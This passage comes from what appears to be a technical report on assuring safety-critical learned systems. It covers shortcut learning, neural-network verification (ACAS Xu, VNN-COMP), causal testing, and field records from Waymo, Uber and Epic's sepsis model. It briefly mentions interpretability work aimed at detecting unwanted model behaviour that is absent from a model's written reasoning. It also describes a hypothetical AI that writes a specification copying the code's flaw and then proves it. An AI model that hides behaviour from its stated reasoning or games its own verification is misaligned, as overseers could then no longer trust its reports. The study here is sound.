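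More data can also introduce shortcuts that people can't see. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. The researchers assigned each kind of object in ImageNet one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings, then recompressed the photographs, varying how often an image got the combination assigned to its object. As this link became stronger, networks trained on the photographs did better on test images with the same link and worse on the original test images. Zech and colleagues had seen the same pattern with hospitals.

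Weak links did no noticeable harm to accuracy, and the natural link between compression and content in ImageNet is weak. But Stojnić and colleagues also found links in a huge collection of captioned web images, where football photographs, for example, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They trained networks on three samples of 6.4 million images each. The network trained on the sample with the strongest links was the least accurate and the most easily misled by camera traces. Blurring the training images, altering their colours and converting some to greyscale made networks much less sensitive to these traces.

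*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that conventionally trained networks often took shortcuts by relying on hair colour or background, and that adding language to the training shifted their attention towards the actual subjects of the images, faces and birds. For models that answer questions about pictures, the test itself may be flawed. *TopoPerception* (2025) describes how a model can sometimes answer from the wording of the question alone, or infer one object from another that usually appears with it. *MVI-Bench* (2025) pairs normal images with misleading ones to detect such cases, and criticises existing tests for checking only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is based on the image.

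### When one score predicts another

Held-out scores can be useful outside their own setting. BiT beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on all five stress tests for which D'Amour and colleagues list results. Researchers have often found that, across many models, accuracy in a new setting rises linearly with accuracy in the original one, a pattern they call "accuracy on the line". In two of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons between hospitals, the external score was not significantly lower than the internal one.

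Sarridis and colleagues measured how closely ImageNet accuracy tracks worst-group accuracy on tests with shortcuts. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.68 for a test with one shortcut, in which hair colour was linked to gender, and 0.27 for UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts. Two models with almost identical ImageNet scores, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on their worst group of cars. The second model's 31.2% is below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two possible answers.

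A large difference in held-out scores therefore helps predict which model will do better elsewhere, but a small difference is of little help. The higher-scoring model can even do worse elsewhere if its advantage comes from the shortcut, as with Zech and colleagues' unbalanced groups.

Some methods are designed to predict a model's accuracy in a new setting without labelled examples from it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail when the labels have a strong but misleading link to some other attribute. A safety engineer would most need a warning in these cases. Without such a link, the methods worked fairly well. On one set of images, the predicted and actual rankings had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the category.

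### From experiments to products

These experiments show that a model can score well by following the wrong rule, and that models with equal scores can follow different rules. A regulator cannot use them to estimate how many products on the market follow a wrong rule, because none of the researchers took a representative sample of products. Zech, DeGrave and their colleagues trained their own networks, UrbanCars consists of composite images, and none of the models was driving a car.

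In their experiments closest to real products, D'Amour and colleagues tested two medical systems designed for practical use and found less dramatic effects. They trained ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.007). They also trained ten copies of a system that classifies skin conditions. Only one of the four skin types they checked showed variation between copies that was hard to explain by chance (p = 0.03). With four checks, the probability of at least one such result by chance is about 11%.

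A manufacturer could run the same experiment on its own product before deciding which copy to sell.

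## Mathematical proof and causal testing of neural networks

Stress tests try one input at a time and check only for problems that somebody has thought of. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region at once, including inputs that nobody would think to try. Causal tests cover fewer inputs than proofs, but they can show what affects a network's output.

### A proof about two neurons

A provable property of a network has the form *for every input in this region, the output stays in that set*. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their method on a network with one input and two hidden neurons. Suppose that the input *x* is a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre (negative if it is to the left), and that the output is the strength of the steering correction:

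h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

output = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that for every *x* from −1 to 1, the output is at most 1.5. Testing can't prove this, because there are infinitely many values of *x*.

The simplest method calculates the range of each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. These *interval bounds* don't settle the question, since 2 is more than 1.5. They are too loose because they allow both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, which doesn't happen for any value of *x*.

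A solver can then split the region in two. If *x* is at least 0, then h₂ is 0, and if *x* is at most 0, then h₁ is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, which is below the limit of 1.5 and proves the property. If the limit had been 0.8, the solver would have found a counterexample such as *x* = 0.9, which anybody can check by running the network.

Sloping bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is never above (1 − x)/2. When the two bounds are added, *x* cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ is never above 1. This works because both bounds are written in terms of the same *x* that both neurons depend on.

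Splitting takes much more computation in larger networks. Each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their solver avoided most of the cases, often splitting on only about a tenth of the neurons before the bounds settled the rest.

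### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested their solver on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that warns unmanned aircraft of collisions. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might have been too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

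Each network has 300 hidden neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the one with the lowest score. Earlier certification work on such systems included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out a bad advisory for an input between the tested ones.

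The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. Seven of them show the range of results:

| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
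| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Unfinished for the 1 network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated by the 1 network checked |

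The violation in the last row was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was supposed to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable behavior, so the property was wrong. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the other one is far away. People have to decide whether a property is a requirement, because a solver can only determine whether the network has it.

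Even ten correct properties would be far from a complete specification, because a network could satisfy all ten and still give strange advice in situations they don't cover. The table comes closer, since it lists advice for every situation on its grid. But the networks are not meant to match it exactly, because their smooth output sometimes works better than the table's stepped output.

### What the tools can prove now

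The slowest of these proofs for a single network took 50 hours in 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all the ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, often in a few seconds. The competition now applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, and there are 186 questions in total. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in the other 47.

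The main track had 3,373 questions of many kinds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Weights in the network | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right advisory for ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
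| Predict the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction stays in the right range or moves in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Classify photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classify small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classify small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
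| Recognise road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winning tool solved all 18 questions about the largest network but failed on more than a third of those about transformers, a type of network with more complicated arithmetic, even though their designers had made them shallower and narrower than usual to make them easier to verify.

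The 94% figure is a fair measure of progress between tools, but it is not the chance that an engineer can verify a new network. Participants vote on which tasks enter the main track, and those who propose a task often remove questions that are too easy or images for which they already know a counterexample.

The tools can also be wrong. The winner gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. On the transformers, a tool that came tenth overall reported 200 proofs out of 200, compared with the winner's 123. The proposers had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, so this task is unlikely to expose a false proof. Two other tasks are designed to catch such errors, one with hidden counterexamples and one with answers that the organisers know in advance.

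Rounding is a subtler problem, because many methods model the network with exact arithmetic, while the computer in the aircraft rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary can appear or disappear depending on how the network is run. Their long-term goal is for each tool to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check, so that a certifier would need to trust only that program.

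### A proof about pixels is not a proof about runways

The ACAS Xu proofs are useful because the network's inputs have a physical meaning. "The other aircraft is directly ahead" can be written as a range of values for two or three of those inputs. But nobody could write down a range of pixel values that corresponds to "there is a runway in the picture", a problem called the *specification gap*.

For images, developers therefore usually prove *local robustness* instead. They prove that the label of a test image stays the same if each colour value changes by no more than a small amount. In one of the competition's tasks, each value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, one such proof covers up to 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with 2,148 digits and far more than anyone could test. But all these images look the same to a person. If the camera moved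 slightly sideways, many of the pixels would change by far more than two steps, and the proof would no longer apply.

A robust network can also be wrong. A network that labels every image "runway" is perfectly robust, because no change to the pixels will alter the label. The network that brakes for crossings instead of people might well be robust too, since changing each pixel slightly does not remove a crossing.

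Developers partly deal with this by measuring *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network gets right and for which they can also prove robustness. Networks trained specifically for this task got 83.5% of the ordinary test images right, and their certified accuracy was 66.0%. When each colour value was allowed to change by 8 steps, the figures for a network trained for that were 57.2% and 35.5%. Certified accuracy is still a percentage of a held-out test set. Each proof covers a tiny box around a test image instead of a single point, but the boxes are still a sample, so the statistical limits on estimating rare failures from samples still apply.

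Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only if someone connects it to a requirement on the system. They propose that the network should translate the image into an explicit list of objects, with its uncertainty about each, because safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move, not pixels. Conventional software would make the decisions from that list, and engineers could verify this software against rules such as "never pass within a metre of a pedestrian". This makes most of the system traceable and confines the gap to the step from the image to the list. However, if the network leaves a pedestrian off the list, no proof that builds on the list accounts for that pedestrian.

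*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes FRET, a NASA tool for making requirements precise enough for software to check. Engineers write the requirements in a restricted form of English. The report gives example requirements for the whole system, the learned component and the model inside it. Writing requirements at all three levels helps engineers trace them forwards from the system to the model, provided that somebody can express them in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

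### Adding the camera and the aircraft to the proof

One way to narrow the gap is to prove that a network tolerates changes to the scene instead of changes to the pixels. The 2026 competition included a task in which a camera in a room moves slightly forwards or turns slightly, and the network must still recognise the same object. The winner settled 99 of 100 questions and proved 93 of them. However, the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. The task also replaces each movement with upper and lower limits for every pixel before the tools start, so the proof has to cover many images that no camera movement could produce.

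Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In an aircraft taxiing task, the generator receives the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. It produces a camera image, which the network uses to steer. The combined network has only four inputs, two of which have a physical meaning. Verification tools check whether the steering stays close to a simple formula across a range of positions and headings. Most tools settled all 60 cases, proving the property in 59 and finding a counterexample in one.

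This is much closer to a requirement an engineer might write, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. If the generator was trained on photographs taken in dry weather, the proof does not cover snow on the taxiway. The argument also still depends on statistics, because someone has to show by sampling that the generator's images are realistic enough.

Other proofs cover the whole control loop, in which the network's output changes what it receives next. In one competition task, a network steers a simulated drone. The network's developers also trained a function *V*, which should be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the controller makes *V* fall at every step from every state in a region, the drone will settle at the target. The two leading tools proved 68 of the task's 80 statements and refuted the other 12,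 while no other tool proved any. The simulated drone is itself a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight, so a proof about a real drone would also have to account for how the real drone differs from that network.

Katz and colleagues had proved properties of single ACAS Xu advisories, but not whether an aircraft that follows them will avoid a collision, which depends on the whole control loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions, using rounded values of the aircraft's positions and headings, and found that the networks were unsafe. In one encounter they keep advising right turns, first weak and then strong, while the distance between the aircraft more than halves. Each of these advisories may look reasonable by itself. The prototype failed the property that the two aircraft never collide, which is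 much closer to the real requirement than any of the original ten properties.

### AI-written proofs and the missing specification

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs at scale. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in the language Lean. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. AI also helps to build the verification tools. Over two months, two people had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers list no incorrect answers from it.

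Proof that takes little effort could be very valuable for conventional software. Suppose an AI tried to prove requirement R1 for the train door controller, that the doors never open above 5 km/h. The attempt would fail because of the `depot_mode` lines. Nobody would have to think of trying `depot_mode`, since a proof has to cover every combination of inputs. When the requirements are complete, proof can replace backward tracing.

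But somebody first had to write R1. For a camera network, the obstacle is that runways and pedestrians have no checkable definition, and a faster prover does not supply one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that large AI models could help by extracting requirements from documents, proposing formal versions and pointing out missing assumptions. They want these models to be assistants rather than authorities, so people or other tools would have to check each draft for consistency, trace it to the system's requirements and compare it with the system's actual behavior. An AI that drafted its specification from the door controller's code might copy the code's behavior, specify that the doors open in depot mode, and then prove that the code meets this specification.

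So far, AI has mainly made proofs easier to produce. This helps where a formal requirement already exists, and may make it worthwhile to write more. Chiatti and colleagues note that guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. AI can reduce the computation, but engineers still have to justify the assumptions.

### Changing one thing in the scene

Causal testing can start without a full specification. A tester changes one factor of a scene, holds the others fixed and sees whether the output changes. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the side markers on two COVID-19 X-rays and saw the network's estimates change. They needed to know only that the marker should make no difference, and did not have to define what the disease looks like in pixels.

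Interventions can also correct a wrong conclusion from driving records. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 2% of people in dry weather and 10% in rain, and darkness makes no difference to it. If it never rained on the daytime drives but rained on half of the night drives, the records will show 2% missed by day and 6% by night. The team might then spend its budget on more night images. A simulator can separate the two factors:

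| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 2% missed | 10% missed |
| **Night** | 2% missed | 10% missed |

Changing one factor in a test while holding everything else fixed can create an unrealistic scene. If testers add raindrops but leave the road dry, they judge the network on a situation that never occurs. They should change the rain and everything it causes, such as puddles and reflections, and leave the rest alone. A causal diagram helps by showing what influences what.

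The same diagram can reduce the number of driving scenarios to test. Twenty conditions that are each present or absent give more than a million combinations. If the diagram shows that only six of these conditions can affect what the camera sees or how the car should respond, 64 combinations cover those six. But if the diagram leaves out a condition that matters, such as the pedestrian crossing in the earlier example, the chosen scenarios may never vary it, so engineers who use causal models this way have to justify them as carefully as any other requirement.

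Where the inputs are physical quantities, proof and causal testing can be combined. A tester might try a few pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, but a solver can check all such pairs. The competition task on aircraft parts, proposed by Collins Aerospace, includes checking whether the predicted remaining life moves in the right direction when the sensor readings shift. Comparing two situations usually means analysing two copies of the network side by side, which Katz and colleagues could do only for small networks in 2017. In 2026, four tools found a counterexample to every one of 50 properties stating that ACAS Xu networks always respond in one direction. As with the earlier 35 violations, somebody still has to decide whether these properties were requirements.

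### Intervening inside the network

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity, for instance by forcing a neuron's output to zero. In the steering network above, switching off h₁ has no effect when the car is left of the centre, but it reduces the output from 0.6 to 0 when the car is 0.6 m to the right. So backward tracing works for these two neurons, since h₁ implements the requirement to correct the car when it is too far right, and h₂ does the same for the left.

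Now suppose that training had left a third neuron in this network:

h₃ = max(0, x − 0.95)

with a weight of 20, so that the output is h₁ + h₂ + 20h₃. At any distance up to 0.95 m the third neuron is silent. If the team tests the network only between −0.9 and 0.9, every test will pass. Switching h₃ off during those tests changes nothing, so the team might conclude that it does nothing. It is the counterpart of the depot lines in the door controller.

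Trying to prove that the output stays within the limit of 1.5 over the whole range would expose h₃, because the output at *x* = 1 is 2. But if h₃'s weight were 8, the output there would be 1.4, and the proof would succeed even though the correction would be 40% too strong. The solver finds unintended behaviour only if it violates a property that somebody has stated. A reviewer who understood what every neuron does would find h₃ in either case.

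*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to reach this kind of understanding for real networks. If it succeeded, engineers could link the parts of a network to requirements and investigate any part that had none. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's many unsolved problems.

Two of the leading teams have since moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts interact, but a complete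 account has proved difficult. The team now prioritises work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting unwanted behaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning, and finding the causes of such behaviour.

Both teams study large language models, which are far larger than a collision-avoidance network with 13,000 weights. Their change of priorities also doesn't prove the original goal impossible, so a full account of a small network in an aircraft may still be achievable. But a manufacturer can't currently expect to buy a method that links every part of a large network to a requirement, and the best-known teams no longer have a complete account as their main aim.

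The work that Lindsey describes is closer to accident investigation. After someone notices that a model has done something unwanted, researchers look inside it for the cause. This can help developers correct the fault and check for related ones. Backward tracing would have to find the fault before it caused any unwanted behaviour.

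## What systems in use have shown on roads and in hospitals

Once a system is in service, its record comes from the conditions it actually meets rather than from a simulator or test set. People can assess that record by counting outcomes, such as injuries per million miles, and comparing them with what happens without the system. They can also check how often the system breaks a particular requirement, such as stopping for a school bus. Driverless taxis in the United States now have a long enough record for both methods, which give very different impressions of the taxis' safety.

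### Crashes per million miles

On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
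|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| An injury in a collision with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published rates and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent random events. They cover only chance variation in Waymo's crash counts, not uncertainty in the human rate.

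Most of the possible error is in the human rate. Waymo calculates it from police reports and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day and includes no snowy city. The human rate also covers all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but Waymo points out that nobody records how many miles such people drive.

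Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes its data for others to check. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles, presented the method in a scientific journal.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, IIHS counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. By the same Poisson calculation, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco.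 In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

The institute still depended on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to disclose. Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but considers the federal data too poor to monitor a large expansion continuously.

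These comparisons are good evidence of a large net benefit on city streets. They capture everything that affected the outcome, including the maps, the remote staff and the mistakes of other drivers, without anyone having to understand how the software works. They are weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo's total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that a fleet would have to drive without a fatal event to show that it matches human drivers, but its page counts deaths together with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the fleet met that test.

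### Taxis that passed stopped school buses

Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop and stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

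Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, wrote to Waymo on 24 November about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving when children get on and off buses. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, the company refused.

Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software would sometimes treat the car as blocking the bus and move it off. The features for priority vehicles already existed, but they had not caused this until the prediction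 method changed.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. After what the company described as successful validation, it installed a correction on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. A trade report filed as testimony with the Oregon Legislature describes a four-hour test in which Waymo tried out two cars with seven school buses. The official who supplied the buses said "another two or three violations" followed.

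In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the company's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

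The figures don't show that the correction had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the agency's first investigation stayed open for almost a year after the correction. A lower rate over a longer period can still produce most of the incidents. Austin's own count did slow down, reaching 19 by late November and rising by only five by mid-January, although the schools were closed for part of that time. Without a published total or a count of encounters with buses, nobody outside the company and the agency can work out the rate before and after the correction.

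### How a safe fleet can keep breaking a rule

None of the school-bus violations described in the recall report ended in a collision, so they do not appear in the crash statistics. Even if they had caused a dozen injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The fleet avoids so many ordinary crashes, especially at intersections, that a serious fault in one rare situation could leave the total almost unchanged.

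The number of violations is also small compared with the number of school buses the cars encounter. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If that means 3,000 a week, and the cars commit 30 violations in 20 weeks, they would comply 99.95% of the time. That would be an excellent score on a held-out test, but the law requires every driver to stop for every bus.

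Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. By the time the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo, it had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This counts in Waymo's favour, but the two numbers can't be used to compare violation rates, because people also meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A violation rate for this rule has to be calculated from that number, not from total mileage.

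Violations by human drivers are also spread over thousands of people, each of whom can be fined. A police official for the Austin schools told The Texas Tribune (2026) that ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket does not change the software, so every car keeps the fault until the company updates it. However, a good correction reaches the whole fleet within days.

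The public record doesn't establish that these cases were failures of a neural network. The recall report attributes the fault to a new prediction method working together with older features, and doesn't specify which of these were learned and which were written by programmers. The later incidents may have different causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account of one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary cars also passed the bus.

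Here a person gave the wrong answer, although a better system might not have needed a person's answer, or might have remained stopped anyway because red lights were flashing in front of it. The requirement *remain stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm* applies to the whole system, so for that requirement it matters little whether the person or the software was at fault. But an engineer who wants to correct the fault has to know whether to change the training data, the rule about priority vehicles or the instructions to staff in Michigan.

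With complete two-way tracing, the engineers who changed the prediction method could have found that the school-bus requirement depended on it and rerun that requirement's tests. There is no public record of whether Waymo had such tracing or what its tests covered before the August release.

### What Uber's test car made of a woman with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs in detail what the software did.

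The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 30 metres. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between "other", meaning an unidentified object, and "vehicle" for more than a second. It changed the label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before the impact.

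Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded her previous positions when predicting her path. It therefore predicted that she would either stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane like ordinary traffic, even though she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it again classified her as a bicycle. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact.

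The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no provision for people who cross outside a crosswalk. A program written entirely by hand could have had the same limitation, whereas the hypothetical network that braked only for people on a crossing had learned its rule from unrepresentative images. Tracing the written requirements to the code would not have exposed the flaw in Uber's system, because nobody had written a requirement to handle such pedestrians. A thorough hazard analysis might have, because it is common knowledge that people cross roads outside crosswalks.

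One might expect unstable labels from a learned classifier faced with an unusual combination, in this case a person on foot beside a bicycle. On their own, these labels need not have been fatal. If the software had kept the object's track when the label changed, it would have had a record of something moving steadily across the road, whatever it was. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety management.

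Ladkin adds that Uber's 40 test vehicles had been involved in 37 incidents, many of them collisions, in the year and a half before the crash. This count alone would not have revealed the missing provision for pedestrians, which investigators found by following a single case through the software second by second. That required access to Uber's logs and design.

### An alarm for sepsis

A model for predicting sepsis in hospital patients is an older example of the gap between a developer's figures and performance in use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, built the model to estimate each patient's risk from their records. It was a form of logistic regression, trained on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals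 used it, although little independent evidence about its performance had been published.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Epic had given its customers AUC figures of 0.76 to 0.83. Over 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis, the AUC was 0.63.

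| At the alert level the hospital used | Result in Michigan |
|---|---|
| Stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerts for patients who did develop sepsis | 843 (12% of alerts) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67% of cases) |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly | 183 (7% of cases) |

The last row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model. A warning is useful only if doctors have not already acted on what it reports, and an AUC doesn't measure that. Part of the difference between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the hospital needed to know how well the model worked on its own patients, by a definition its doctors would accept, and for that purpose Epic's figures were far too optimistic.

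*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a later study from the same university, counted only the predictions that the model made before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis. On those predictions, the model's AUC fell to around 0.5, no better than guessing. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the records that the model uses. Some of its apparent skill evidently came from detecting the doctors' suspicion, much as the X-ray networks had learned to recognise the hospital.

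These results are for the model's first version. Epic has since released a second version, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. This is a sensible way to handle differences between hospitals, but each hospital may end up with a different model. A good result in Michigan would then be weaker evidence about a hospital in Ohio than when both used the same model.

Even a good AUC in every hospital would not show whether the alarm helps patients. Doctors may ignore the alerts, or spend time on false ones when other patients need them. To measure the net effect, a hospital has to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the alarm, as the crash studies compare driving with and without a human at the wheel.

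### Updates and new places

Waymo's fleet had passed 100 million driverless miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. The software release that led its cars to drive past school buses is dated 20 August. The earlier record, like any failure rate, applied only to the software that had produced it. A good record over many releases is still a reason for some confidence in the next one, especially if the engineers and procedures stay the same.

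Monitoring in service caught the fault fairly quickly. The August release went into broad use in mid-September, Waymo later traced the first known event to 22 September, and every affected car had the correction by 17 November. At two million miles a week, even a rare fault soon turns up. Nobody was hit, but children getting on and off buses were exposed to the fault for those two months, because this method produces evidence only after the public is exposed to the risk. Waymo itself uses a separate assessment, not the crash comparison, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

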